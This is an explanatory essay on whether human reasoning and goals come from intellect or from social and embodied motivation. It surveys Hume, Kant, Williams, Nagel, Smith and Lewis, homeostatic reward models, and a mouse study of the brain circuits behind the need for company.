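# Whether human reasoning is grounded in social and embodied motivation rather than intellect

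## What does it mean to say that reasoning rests on motivation?

People can think about how to reach their goals, but whether the goals can also come from thinking is an old dispute. One view is that a person can work out by abstract thought what is worth wanting. The other is that people get their goals from being social animals with bodies, raised and taught by others, and that thought does little more than serve those goals. Philosophers began the argument, and psychologists, neuroscientists and anthropologists have since contributed experiments and fieldwork.

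The idea of reason as a ruler is ancient. Plato, in *Phaedrus*, likened the human soul to a charioteer driving two winged horses, one of noble breed and one the opposite. *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, by Mattey, traces the idea that reason deserves to win its conflict with passion at least as far back as Plato's *Republic*, and names the Stoics as its most prominent champions. Plato's pupil Aristotle, in the *Politics*, called man a political animal by nature and wrote of a social instinct in everyone, but he also made reason the mark of human nature, so his work does not easily support either side. In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Immanuel Kant disagreed, arguing that people can find a moral law by reason alone, whatever they want.

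### The basic terms

*Inference* is any step from information to a conclusion, whether or not the person notices taking it. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber point out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that inference occurs in perception and the control of movement as well as in thought. Someone running to catch a ball infers where it will land but usually could not say how. *Reasoning* is inference in which a person is aware of both the conclusion and the considerations that support it.

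In *What is inference?* (2012), Paul Boghossian describes a man who wakes and remembers that it rained last night. The man knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. (Boghossian uses "inference" in a narrower sense, for what this report calls reasoning with beliefs.) Boghossian argues that this counts as reasoning only if the man takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. It is not enough for the earlier thoughts to cause the later one. A habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may always set off the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but he has not inferred the second thought from the first. Similarly, a report that a feeling led a person to a belief is not enough to show whether the person reasoned.

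*Intellect* means the capacity for abstract thought, considered apart from what a person wants or feels. *Motivation* is whatever moves a creature to act, such as desires, drives and emotions. It need not be felt intensely. Hume thought people regularly mistake their calmer desires for reason because those desires cause so little disturbance.

A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it helps her reach another goal. Hume illustrates the difference in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* with a chain of questions. A man asked why he exercises says that he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. He could instead say that he needs health to work, work to earn money, and money to get pleasure, but that chain ends too. Hume argues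 that such chains can't go on forever, because unless a person wants something for its own sake, he has no reason to want the things that lead to it.

### Four claims about one student

A student who has eaten meat all her life reads an argument in a philosophy class that it is wrong to cause serious suffering without a good reason, that factory farms cause serious suffering, and that liking the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. She discusses it for an hour, finds no flaw in it, and within a month has stopped eating meat. The case is realistic, since *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) found that students bought less meat after a class of this kind.

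Something similar happened to one of those three researchers, the philosopher Peter Singer, when he was a student at Oxford. Robert Garner's *The Origins of a Friendship Group* (2019) tells how Singer got talking to another student, Richard Keshen, after a lecture on free will and moral responsibility in the autumn of 1970. Keshen invited him to lunch, asked whether the spaghetti sauce contained meat, and took a salad when told it did. Singer asked him why. He later called that lunch the "decisive formative experience of my life", according to Voices from Oxford's *Peter Singer interviewed by Sung Hee Kim*. His own memoir, *The Oxford Vegetarians*, describes a small group of fellow students around Keshen. Singer encountered the arguments and made the new friends at the same time, so an observer would have trouble saying which changed his mind.

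"Reasoning rests on motivation" can mean at least four things about such a person.

The **origin claim** is that final goals come from biology and upbringing, and that reasoning only finds the means to them. On this view, the student already cared about suffering, perhaps from inborn sympathy or because her parents scolded her for kicking the dog. In class she learned that her lunches conflicted with something she already wanted, so giving up meat became an instrumental goal. Singer describes his own vegetarianism as "a means to an end rather than an end in itself". That fits the origin claim but does not establish it, since it leaves open where the end came from.

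Rationalists, in the sense used here, deny the origin claim. They hold that reason can by itself give a person a final goal or change one. On this view, the student may have walked into the class indifferent to pigs and followed the argument to a concern she had never had. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, comes close to this view but concedes much to the other side. He accepts that ethics began in the evolved practices of social animals. But he argues that people who must justify their conduct to a whole group can come to see that their own interests matter no more than the similar interests of others, and that any rational being could in principle see this. Singer writes that "reason can master our genes". He treats what it is rational for a single individual to do as a separate question. He also says that the principle of equal interests would be empty in a universe where nobody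 preferred anything, so even he does not picture reason working without wants to reason about.

The **function claim** is that reasoning evolved for social purposes. In Mercier and Sperber's version, it evolved chiefly for producing and judging arguments between people. They use "function" in the biological sense, meaning the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, as human feet serve for both running and walking, but feet are better built for walking, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. The opposing view, which Mercier and Sperber call the classical view and trace to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning serves mainly to improve the individual's own beliefs and decisions. If the function claim is right, a seminar in which others try to convince the student and she looks for weak points is close to the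 setting in which her ability evolved. On the classical view, the discussion was a convenience, and her ability is at least as well suited to studying the book alone.

We can't tell from either answer what the student wanted that afternoon. An appetite's evolutionary function need not be the aim of the person who has it, as when people use contraception. She may likewise have wanted only the truth about meat. A trait can also acquire new functions. The psychologist Jonathan Evans, in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that it later came to support reflective thinking and important decisions.

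According to the **dependence claim**, reasoning fails without feeling, or without a body. If the student had felt nothing at the thought of an animal in a crate, she might have repeated every step of the argument and still been unable to weigh it or decide. Someone who denies the claim will say that feelings may accompany, help or hinder her reasoning, but that a mind with no feelings and no body could take the same steps to the same conclusion.

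The dependence claim is that reasoning itself would go badly without motivation. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that people need some motive to start reasoning. Hume describes a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Without those wants he would not bother, but nothing in the example suggests that he would get the sum wrong. Hume also remarks in the same chapter that reason generally works without any noticeable emotion.

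Last, the **formation claim** is that abstract reasoning is a taught skill, like reading. On this view, the student could follow the argument because years of schooling had trained her to accept a premise for the sake of discussion and see where it led. Opponents hold that the ability develops in any healthy child, and that schools add subject matter and vocabulary. Both sides can use an example from Boghossian. Two children, Luke and Drew, are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle against a tree, thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, and Luke presumably had no lessons in it. A defender of the formation claim can agree, but reply that reasoning about a game in plain view is very different from following an argument about farms the student has never visited. The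 two sides disagree about how far a child can progress from the first to the second without a teacher.

### How the claims come apart

These claims tend to travel together, and a person who accepts one often feels committed to the rest. Logic does not require it.

We can imagine people whose final goals all come from inborn drives and childhood training. Their ancestors evolved reasoning to track game on their own, and their reasoning develops without instruction and keeps working even when an injury takes away all feeling. Only the origin claim is true of them. They would still have goals after the injury, just as a person can keep a promise after losing the affection that led them to make it.

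Suppose that reasoning evolved for persuading other people, but that it develops without teaching, works without feeling, and can lead a person to final goals that neither her genes nor her parents gave her. Only the function claim would then be true. As Evans's reply suggests, an ability can come to do more than it was selected for.

Dependence could also hold without the other claims. A mathematician needs a beating heart to prove anything, but her heart doesn't explain which theorem she proves. Feeling might likewise be necessary for reasoning without explaining its conclusions. In that case, reasoning could still have evolved for solitary problem-solving, mature without teachers and give people new final goals.

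Abstract reasoning has no evolved function of its own if it forms through teaching, as an invention that each generation has to pass on to the next, like long division. In that case, it might also work perfectly well in a person without feeling, and it might lead some pupils to final goals that would have appalled their teachers.

Some of these claims fit together more easily than others. Anyone who accepts both the function claim and the formation claim has to say that evolution supplies a basic ability to exchange reasons and teaching supplies the abstract part. The origin and dependence claims fit together easily, because a person who gets all her goals from feeling has an obvious use for feeling when she deliberates. But evidence for one of the four claims is not automatically evidence for another. If a patient decided badly after losing some emotional capacity, we would learn something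 about dependence but very little about why reasoning evolved.

### "Social" and "embodied"

A motive can be embodied without being social, but people who say that human thought is rooted in motivation often call that motivation "social and embodied" as though the two words meant the same thing. Hunger and thirst are embodied motives that even a castaway has. The wish for a good reputation is a social motive, and it makes sense only where there are other people to form an opinion of someone. Hume thought that human instincts included the love of life, which a wholly solitary creature could have, and kindness to children, which needs another person as its object.

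Aristotle made a related distinction between voice and speech. He wrote that other animals use voice to signal pleasure and pain to one another, but only humans have speech, which lets them set out what is just and unjust. In his view, sharing a sense of what is just and unjust makes a family or a state, so the common life he called political requires more than the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

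Social and embodied motives overlap in practice, since loneliness can be as physical as a stomach ache, but the student's example still shows the difference. She may have changed her diet partly because a film of a slaughterhouse made her feel sick, which is an embodied response, or because she wanted to be like the classmates she admired, which is a social motive. Concern for the pigs themselves fits neither label neatly, because it does not serve her own bodily needs and is not a social drive in the strict sense of an inborn motive directed at members of one's own species. An argument that human goals are social therefore needs different evidence from an argument that they are embodied.

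### Why an origin does not settle a justification

Suppose the student's uncle tells her that she objects to eating meat only because she grew up in a soft-hearted family and then met a persuasive lecturer. He may be right about the causes. If he concludes from this alone that her objection is unfounded, he commits what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy* ("genetic" here means "to do with origins"). The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term, according to the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), which gives the standard example of someone opposing smoking bans today because the Nazis restricted smoking. The evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects the error with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's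 1938 distinction between the context in which people discover an idea and the context in which they justify it.

Every belief has a history of this kind. In *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan notes that she believes Paris is the capital of France because she exists, has the necessary concepts and learned it from somebody. None of that gives her reason to doubt it.

The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, though. *The Genetic Fallacy* asks what could make a belief reliable if not the process that produced it. If the student took her figures about farms from a friend who makes up statistics, learning this should shake her confidence in them. It is harder to say which origins are damaging. Srinivasan examines the proposal that a belief is not knowledge if the person would hold it even if it were false. Nobody's belief that he is not a handless brain in a vat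 could pass this test, and much of what we ordinarily count as knowledge may then fail to be knowledge too. The proposal also rests on a judgment about knowledge that was itself shaped by somebody's education. Srinivasan does not think this disposes of the worry, because a sceptic who cannot defend his conclusion by his own standards may still be right, and may have shown that the rest of us hold standards that undermine themselves.

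A final goal is harder to check than a belief about farms, which the student can check by visiting one. She wants the goal for its own sake, so she cannot check it by asking what it is good for. Hume held that a desire can be unreasonable only through a false belief that accompanies it, while rationalists think a final goal can itself be open to rational criticism. On either view, the origin of a goal does not by itself settle whether the goal is justified. If evolution gave the student her sympathy for animals and her uncle his taste for beef, that would not show whether either is justified. Showing that she had reasoned her way to her concern would not be enough either, because she might have reasoned badly.

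## Can reason alone give a person a goal?

The student who gave up meat may have acquired a new final goal in her philosophy class. Rationalists think an argument can give someone such a goal, but Hume thought this was impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the dominant view is probably still the *Humean theory of motivation*, which holds that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. But not everyone who defends this theory agrees with Hume that reason has no power over final goals.

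### Hume's argument

People reason about abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and about causes and effects, which they learn from experience. Hume expected few people to dispute that mathematics alone motivates no one. Learning that something works does change what people do, but he argued that this reasoning only redirects an impulse that comes from elsewhere. Someone who expects pain from an object feels an aversion to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever they find to be a cause of that pain. If they cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not motivate them.

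Hume concluded that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and reason has none of its own.

Hume also argued that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot be false. In his view, a man's anger, like his height, refers to nothing beyond itself, so it cannot contradict the truth. He therefore held that only a false belief can make a desire unreasonable, as when someone longs for a fruit because he wrongly believes it tastes good. Hume accepted the consequence that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. The modern claim that any intelligence could have any goal is closely related to this remark.

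Hume's argument about passions is the weaker of the two, because passions can be about things. Anger is usually at someone for something, and a desire for fruit is about fruit. His argument about causes is better, but it assumes that his list of what reason does is complete. The list leaves out recognising what is worth wanting, and he does not show that reason cannot do this.

His account also does not handle one case. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, imagines a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy it. Even if all his beliefs are true and he draws the right conclusions from them, he still seems grossly irrational. Smith concludes that reason has at least one rule for desires as well as for beliefs, roughly that someone who wants an end should want the means to it. The rule needs careful wording. Smith wants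 money and could get some by killing his wife for the insurance, but he is not irrational for having no wish to, because other things he wants rule it out. Even with that repair, the rule only covers what people should want given what they already want, and a rationalist needs something stronger.

### Direction of fit

Smith's best-known argument for the Humean theory, published in 1987, replaces Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. It relies on an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do* (Gibbons, 2009) retells her example, in which a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words. But if the man's purchases do not match his own list, the mistake is in his shopping, and if they do not match the detective's, the mistake is in the detective's record.

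Beliefs are like the record, in that someone who finds that a belief does not match the world has grounds to change the belief. Desires are like the list, because someone who finds that the world does not match a desire has grounds to change the world. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. Smith's argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal. (A motivating reason is the state of mind that explains what a person is trying to do.)
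2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

The first premise reflects how we explain actions by their purposes. The second also seems plausible. If a woman's goal is to have a window closed and she finds it open, she has grounds to close it but none to give up the goal. The argument depends most on the third premise, which denies that a belief could ever be a state of this kind. Smith supports it with a test. When a person perceives that something is not so, her belief that it is so tends to disappear, while her desire that it be so tends to last and dispose her to make it so.

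Gibbons finds it hard to think of cases that pass the test. A fan who hopes that his team won last night stops hoping when he hears that it lost. A Humean might answer that a frustrated desire gives way to a desire for the next best thing, but frustrated beliefs behave the same way. Someone who thought his wife was at home and finds that she isn't will probably come to believe that she will be home soon. The only remaining difference is that desires, unlike beliefs, dispose people to act, which is the conclusion Smith set out to prove. Anscombe's own point was also more modest than Smith's, since she allowed that a shopping list can itself be mistaken, as when someone shopping in Oxford lists tackle for catching sharks.

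These objections weaken Smith's test more than they weaken the distinction, which most people grasp at once from the shopping list. A more important limit is that the argument, even if sound, shows only that a desire is present whenever someone acts, not where the desire came from. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith's original paper, argued that he had failed to bring out the central issue between the two sides.

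Smith later drew the distinction differently. When Boghossian's waking man concludes that the streets are wet, his earlier beliefs explain the new one, but nobody would call them his motives for holding it. Smith argues that a belief might similarly lead rationally to a desire without being a motive. A rationalist can therefore accept that only desires motivate. Looking back on his book *The Moral Problem*, Smith remained convinced that a form of moral rationalism was correct. Although he is the best-known modern defender of the Humean theory of motivation, he does not use it to show that reason cannot give people goals.

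### What a person already cares about

Smith's argument concerns what moves people when they act, but people can also have reasons that they ignore. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, asked what makes it true that someone has a reason. He answered that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with her "subjective motivational set", which is roughly everything she already cares about. The set includes her desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction, none of which need be selfish. Reasons that meet this condition are *internal reasons*. An *external reason* would be one that a person had regardless of what she cared about.

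A man who wants a gin and tonic, and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams held that he has no such reason, because he wants to drink it only because he falsely believes it is gin. A person can also have a reason she does not know about.

Williams also thought that deliberation includes much more than finding means to an end. A person may work out how to fit two aims into one week, or decide what would count as an entertaining evening. She may imagine a plan more vividly and lose her desire for it, or come to want something she had never thought of. Williams said that reasoning can produce new motivations in these ways.

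Williams illustrated the limits of reasoning with a Henry James story about Owen Wingrave, a young man whose family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His relatives might say he has an external reason to enlist, meaning one that applies whatever he cares about. Williams replied that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that Owen could act on this one only if he came to believe in it and so acquired a new motive. A moving speech from his family might persuade him, but someone who believes in external reasons must show that Owen would come to the belief by deliberating correctly. Yet nothing Owen cares about leads to the army, so he has no motive to deliberate from. Williams concluded that the charge of irrationality against Owen is "bluff", though his family could still call him selfish or inconsiderate,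 and might be right.

It is harder to say what this argument rules out. Williams accepted that no sharp boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion, and considered this a merit of his account. Almost anyone who has grown up among other people cares about something a good argument could appeal to. If the student had even a slight dislike of cruelty, Williams could describe her new concern for pigs as the result of reasoning from what she already cared about. His account would then allow reasoning to change her goals greatly, and would exclude only a change that didn't start from any existing concern.

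### Desires that come from reasons

Kant thought that reason alone could give a person a goal. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), he held that a person can know by pure reason what is right, and that this knowledge alone gives her a reason to do it. He thought a moral person would feel respect for the moral law, but that reason itself would produce this feeling.

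Thomas Nagel defended a similar position in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), starting with prudence. Suppose a woman has run out of milk. She does not want any tonight, but she goes to the shop because she knows she will want some at breakfast. Her belief about tomorrow seems enough to make the trip sensible. A Humean will say that she must also have a present desire to satisfy her future wants. Nagel could agree that she has this desire, but he asked how she came to have it. He thought that a person who sees today as just one day in her life, no more real than tomorrow, already has a reason to provide for tomorrow, and that recognising this reason can produce the desire.

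Nagel called desires of this kind *motivated desires*. *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (May, 2013) illustrates the term with a man who wants a painkiller because he wants to get rid of his headache. An unmotivated desire simply occurs, like a sudden urge to touch somebody's elbow. Everyone accepts that one desire can produce another, as in the headache case. Nagel further claimed that a belief can sometimes produce a desire without any earlier desire.

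Humeans often reply that something must connect the belief to the new desire, and that only another desire could. Nagel thought this was like supposing that every inference needs an extra belief behind it. Lewis Carroll showed the problem with that idea in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts an argument's premises but asks why he must accept its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise, that if the earlier ones are true then so is the conclusion, and the tortoise asks the same question again. At some point a reasoner must draw the inference without adding another premise. On Nagel's view, a person may likewise go straight from seeing a reason to having a desire, because she is disposed to.

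A Humean might say that a lasting disposition to want whatever seems right is what people mean by a desire to do right. May answers that a bare disposition has no object and sets no goal, so it is not a desire in the relevant sense. Here the two sides seem to agree on what happens in the woman's mind but disagree on what to call it.

Smith reports that in 1986 Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, separated *content scepticism*, which is doubt about whether reason has any principles that tell people what to do, from *motivational scepticism*, which is doubt about whether reason can move people. She made the more general charge that motivational scepticism has no independent support. Suppose it were a principle of reason, as Nagel thought, that another person's wanting something gives you a reason to help them get it. A fully rational person who saw that someone wanted help would then come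 to want to help. So nobody can rule out such a principle by saying that reason cannot move people, because they would first need to show on other grounds that no such principle exists.

This charge is a serious problem for Williams. He says that Owen has nothing to deliberate from, but that settles the matter only if rational deliberation always starts from something the person cares about, which Kantians deny. The charge is less serious for Smith, because his argument from direction of fit makes no assumption about which principles reason contains. Smith therefore rejects Korsgaard's claim that beliefs can be motives but allows that they might rationally lead to desires, which is what a rationalist needs to argue that reason can give people goals.

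T. M. Scanlon questioned whether desires explain as much as Humeans suppose. In one of his examples, which May adapts, a man has to give a friend unwelcome news. He does not want to, but he believes he should, and he does. Scanlon argued more broadly that when a person has a desire, in the usual sense, something keeps striking her as a reason. Her judgments about reasons would then explain most of what Humeans explain by desire. A case that May borrows from Warren Quinn supports this view. A man turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he has no wish for music or news and no dislike of silence. He has an urge, but we still do not understand what reason he sees to turn on radios.

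### Which side has to prove its case?

Neither side can check whether the man with the bad news had an earlier desire. May argues that the Humean should therefore have to show that he did. He uses Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta, who grows up comfortably in a small town and then, at university, sees a film about badly treated textile workers. She comes to believe that she ought to help, and because of that belief she spends a few hours a week supporting a boycott. A Humean must add an earlier desire to this story, such as a wish to do whatever is right. Ordinary explanations of action don't include such a desire. For example, when the governor of Florida proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, he said he was doing it because he thought it was "the right thing to do".

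May found roughly 35 million web results for phrases that explain an action by saying that it was right or that the person believed it was, and 4.5 million for phrases that mention a desire, such as "because he wanted to do the right thing". This is weak evidence, since people tend to leave out what seems obvious. May himself uses ordinary explanations only to choose between views that are otherwise equally well supported.

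He also borrows an argument from Smith about a man who becomes a utilitarian after reading Peter Singer and starts to help strangers as much as his own family. Later the man changes his mind and favours his family again. The simplest explanation is that his desires changed with his beliefs. If a constant desire to do right explained his behaviour instead, then he never wanted to help strangers for their own sake, only because he thought it was right. That would be an odd description of many people who change their moral views.

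Neil Sinhababu, a Humean, answers that Roberta's shock and dismay at the film are evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer. This evidence is separate from the act that the desire is supposed to explain, so his reply is better than inventing a desire to fit the theory. He also argues that a theory on which beliefs and desires always work together is simpler than one that adds another way for desires to arise. May doubts that simplicity counts for much here, since psychologists have repeatedly had to divide what looked like a single faculty, such as memory.

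May's argument gives Humeans a reason to say more, but it does not show whether an earlier desire moved Roberta. The case for such a desire would be much weaker if she had seen films about suffering all her life without any distress, but the example leaves this out.

### Could wanting something just be believing it good?

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that would be good. Lewis, a Humean, says that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate is cold. He then tries to refute the rival view, that the belief motivated your vote, by expressing one version of it as an equation.

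Let A be the proposition that Neiss gets the job.

- P(A) is how probable a person thinks A is, from 0 to 1.
- V(A) is how strongly she wants A to be true, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1.
- Å, pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that A would be good.
- P(Å | A) is the probability she would give to Å if she learned that A was true.

The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that, for any rational person and any A,

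V(A) = P(Å).

She wants Neiss to get the job exactly as much as she believes that it would be good, and this must stay true as she learns more. The proof in Lewis's first paper was complicated, but he later gave a shorter one:

1. Suppose she learns that A is true. If the thesis still holds, the strength of her desire for A is now P(Å | A).
2. Lewis assumed that learning A does not change how strongly she wants A. The strength of her desire is therefore still V(A), which the thesis sets equal to P(Å).
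3. So P(Å) = P(Å | A). In other words, the news that Neiss got the job can never change her opinion about whether it was good.
4. Ordinary learning breaks this equality. Suppose she gives A and Å a probability of 1/2 each and thinks them unrelated, so that each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 1/4. A colleague then tells her only that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of 1/3 each. Å is true in two of the three, so P(Å) is now 2/3. But of the two combinations in which A is true, Å is true in one, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2.

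A rational person who revises her beliefs in the standard way therefore cannot satisfy the equation, except in trivial cases.

The assumption in step 2 is doubtful. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that it conflicts with the very theory of decision that Lewis was using, in which V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Something a person already knows is no longer news. For any proposition B, the theory requires that

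V(B) × P(B) + V(not-B) × P(not-B) = V(B or not-B).

The right-hand side is the value of learning something that was already certain, and that value never changes. As P(B) rises towards 1, P(not-B) falls towards 0, so V(B) must approach that fixed value. Learning that A is true therefore generally changes V(A). Lewis's equation still fails, though, because the paper also gives a counterexample that does not depend on the faulty assumption.

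Another reply is that the equation is not a sensible version of the view. Suppose one treatment will almost certainly do a patient a little good, and another has an even chance of saving her life. She is surer that the first would be good, but she may reasonably want the second more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person's desire for something matches its expected goodness, which depends on how good and how likely each outcome is. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory, and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it.

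Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis's proof keeps the meaning of "good" fixed while the person changes her mind. If what is good depends partly on her own state of mind, then Å, the proposition that something is good, can change along with her beliefs, and the proof fails. Lewis had foreseen this objection and thought it too easy, since it gives up on objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that the objection succeeds even if it is easy.

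Even if a person's desires perfectly matched her beliefs about what is good, we could not tell from the match whether she came to want things because she judged them good or judged them good because she wanted them. Lewis's result rules out one simple way of equating desire with belief, but it does not affect Nagel's claim that a belief can produce a desire.

### Does reason change what desire is?

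Hume and Kant disagreed about whether reason can move people, but both can easily be read as holding that desires arise by themselves, as they do in other animals, and that reason then serves or overrules them. The philosopher Matthew Boyle calls views of this kind *additive*. On these views, humans have the same kind of perception and desire as other animals, plus an ability to reflect on what they perceive and want. Boyle defends a *transformative* view, on which the ability to reason changes what it is to perceive and to want.

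On the transformative view, a person's desire for lunch differs from a dog's desire for food because it already involves some idea of lunch as worth having. The view thereby explains why we can ask a hungry woman why she wants to eat now and not at two. She may say that she has a meeting at two, or that she has no particular reason, but the question makes sense to her. John McDowell and Alasdair MacIntyre, who hold related views, think upbringing plays a large part in how people come to want things in this way.

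Boyle thinks additive views have trouble explaining how the two parts work together. If hunger is only a push, it can cause a thought, but it is hard to see how it could give the woman a consideration to reason from. Boghossian's example of a depressed man whose cheerful thoughts set off gloomy ones shows that one thought can cause another without supporting it. Boyle also asks what makes the creature that wants lunch and the one that thinks about it a single person.

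Cravings are the obvious difficulty for the transformative view. Someone who fasts for good reasons stays hungry despite those reasons. A defender of the view can say that food still appears good to her in one way, although she judges that she should not eat. An additive theorist will find it simpler to say that she has the same hunger a dog has, and also an opinion about it.

If Boyle is right, the question of whether reason *alone* can give a person a goal is badly framed. Adult human desires would already involve reason, so there would be no purely animal desires for reason to help satisfy. The claim that a person's goals come from biology and upbringing would also need restating, since these could supply her goals only by also shaping how she reasons about them.

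### What experiments could show

Several of the disagreements are partly about facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's motivation usually shifts when their moral judgments do, though some philosophers doubt how reliably this happens. Researchers can measure how reliable the shift is and whether people's earlier concerns predict who changes. If students who showed no concern for animals before a class gave up meat as often as those who did, Sinhababu's kind of explanation would be harder to defend. If only the students who already cared changed their diets, the rationalist would have less to explain. Patients whose brain damage has blunted their feelings could provide another test, if they still judged what was right but no longer cared to do it.

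Such results would be weak evidence if Humeans could always explain them by supposing a hidden desire. May cites R. Jay Wallace's warning that introspection cannot settle the matter, because "desire" in this debate includes states that people are not aware of. Experimenters would need signs of a desire other than the behaviour it explains, such as what catches a person's attention or what disappoints them, and both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a sign.

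Experiments are less useful for assessing Boyle's contrast. Physiologists may find that hunger works through much the same mechanisms in people and dogs, but a transformative theorist can accept this and still hold that people want food in a different way. No measurement could settle whether Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army, or whether it would be irrational to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, because those are questions about what people should want.

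*Belief and Motivation* (2013) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether a belief can make a motivation rational, and experiments can't settle that question either. James Lenman, another Humean, accepts that Roberta's belief might cause her desire to help without any earlier desire, but he denies that this would explain the desire rationally. If a psychologist traced every step from the film to the boycott and found no earlier wish that people not suffer, Lenman could accept the finding. He would say that the belief had caused the desire as a blow to the head might, while May would say that Roberta had seen a good reason to help.

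## Which human goals come from being a social mammal?

A newborn wants milk and warmth, and soon wants company, long before she could have reasoned her way to any of these. Humeans and rationalists can agree on this, but they disagree about how far an adult's goals grow out of such early wants. Knowing how a brain produces wants helps in judging that question.

### Wants as distances from a set level

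The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set level, and a need arises when one of them drifts away. This regulation is *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea into a formula. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the set levels and h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels, an animal's total *drive* is

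D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants that fix how steeply the drive grows. The *reward* from an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = D before the event − D after it.

Keramati and Gutkin meant the formula for bodily quantities, so applying it to company is only an illustration. Suppose an hour of company raises a woman's level by one unit, and let n = 4 and m = 2. If she lacks only company, her drive is the square of her shortfall.

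- After an ordinary day she is 2 units short. An hour with a friend leaves her 1 unit short, so her drive falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3.
- After a long isolation she is 6 units short. The same hour leaves her 5 units short, so her drive falls from 36 to 25 and the reward is 11.
- If she already has all the company she needs, another hour takes her past the set level. Her drive rises from 0 to 1, and the reward is −1.

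The hour is worth nearly four times as much after isolation. This depends on choosing n > m > 1. If n and m were both 1, the hour would be worth 1 unit whether she was 2 units short or 6.

In this model, a shortage of one thing also lowers the value of meeting another need. If the isolated woman is 6 units short of food as well, the hour lowers her drive from about 50.9 to about 43.8, so the hour's value is about 7 instead of 11.

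An animal's rewards over a day add up to the difference between its drive at the start and at the end, because everything in between cancels. An animal that maximised this plain total would have no reason to avoid hours of misery along the way. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the result changes if the animal gives less weight to later rewards. The behaviour that collects the most reward then also keeps the body closest to its set levels, with later deviations likewise counting for less.

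The brain must register a reward before digestion, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it uses taste and smell to estimate how much something will reduce a need. This would explain why, in an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight into the stomach. It would also explain why animals can want things that don't meet the underlying need, such as saccharin, which they like even though it has no calories.

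### The need for company in mice

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has looked for brain cells that regulate the need for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with, kept them alone for up to five days, and measured how much they interacted when reunited. Longer isolation led to more interaction, though it made no further difference after the fifth day. One hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

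The researchers then recorded from a small part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps control hunger and thirst. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet when her companion returned. A second group, silent during isolation, became active at the reunion. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac compares such a system to a "counter" that tracks how much an animal needs to restore.

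To find out whether these cells control behaviour, the team altered them so that light could switch them on or off. Switching on the isolation cells made mice seek contact even when they already had company. The mice also avoided the chamber where this happened, so the activity was probably unpleasant. Switching the same cells off in isolated mice weakened their rebound. Switching on the reunion cells also weakened it, and the mice preferred the chamber where that happened. Switching off the reunion cells should have prolonged the rebound but did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that mice have other ways of registering that they have had enough company.

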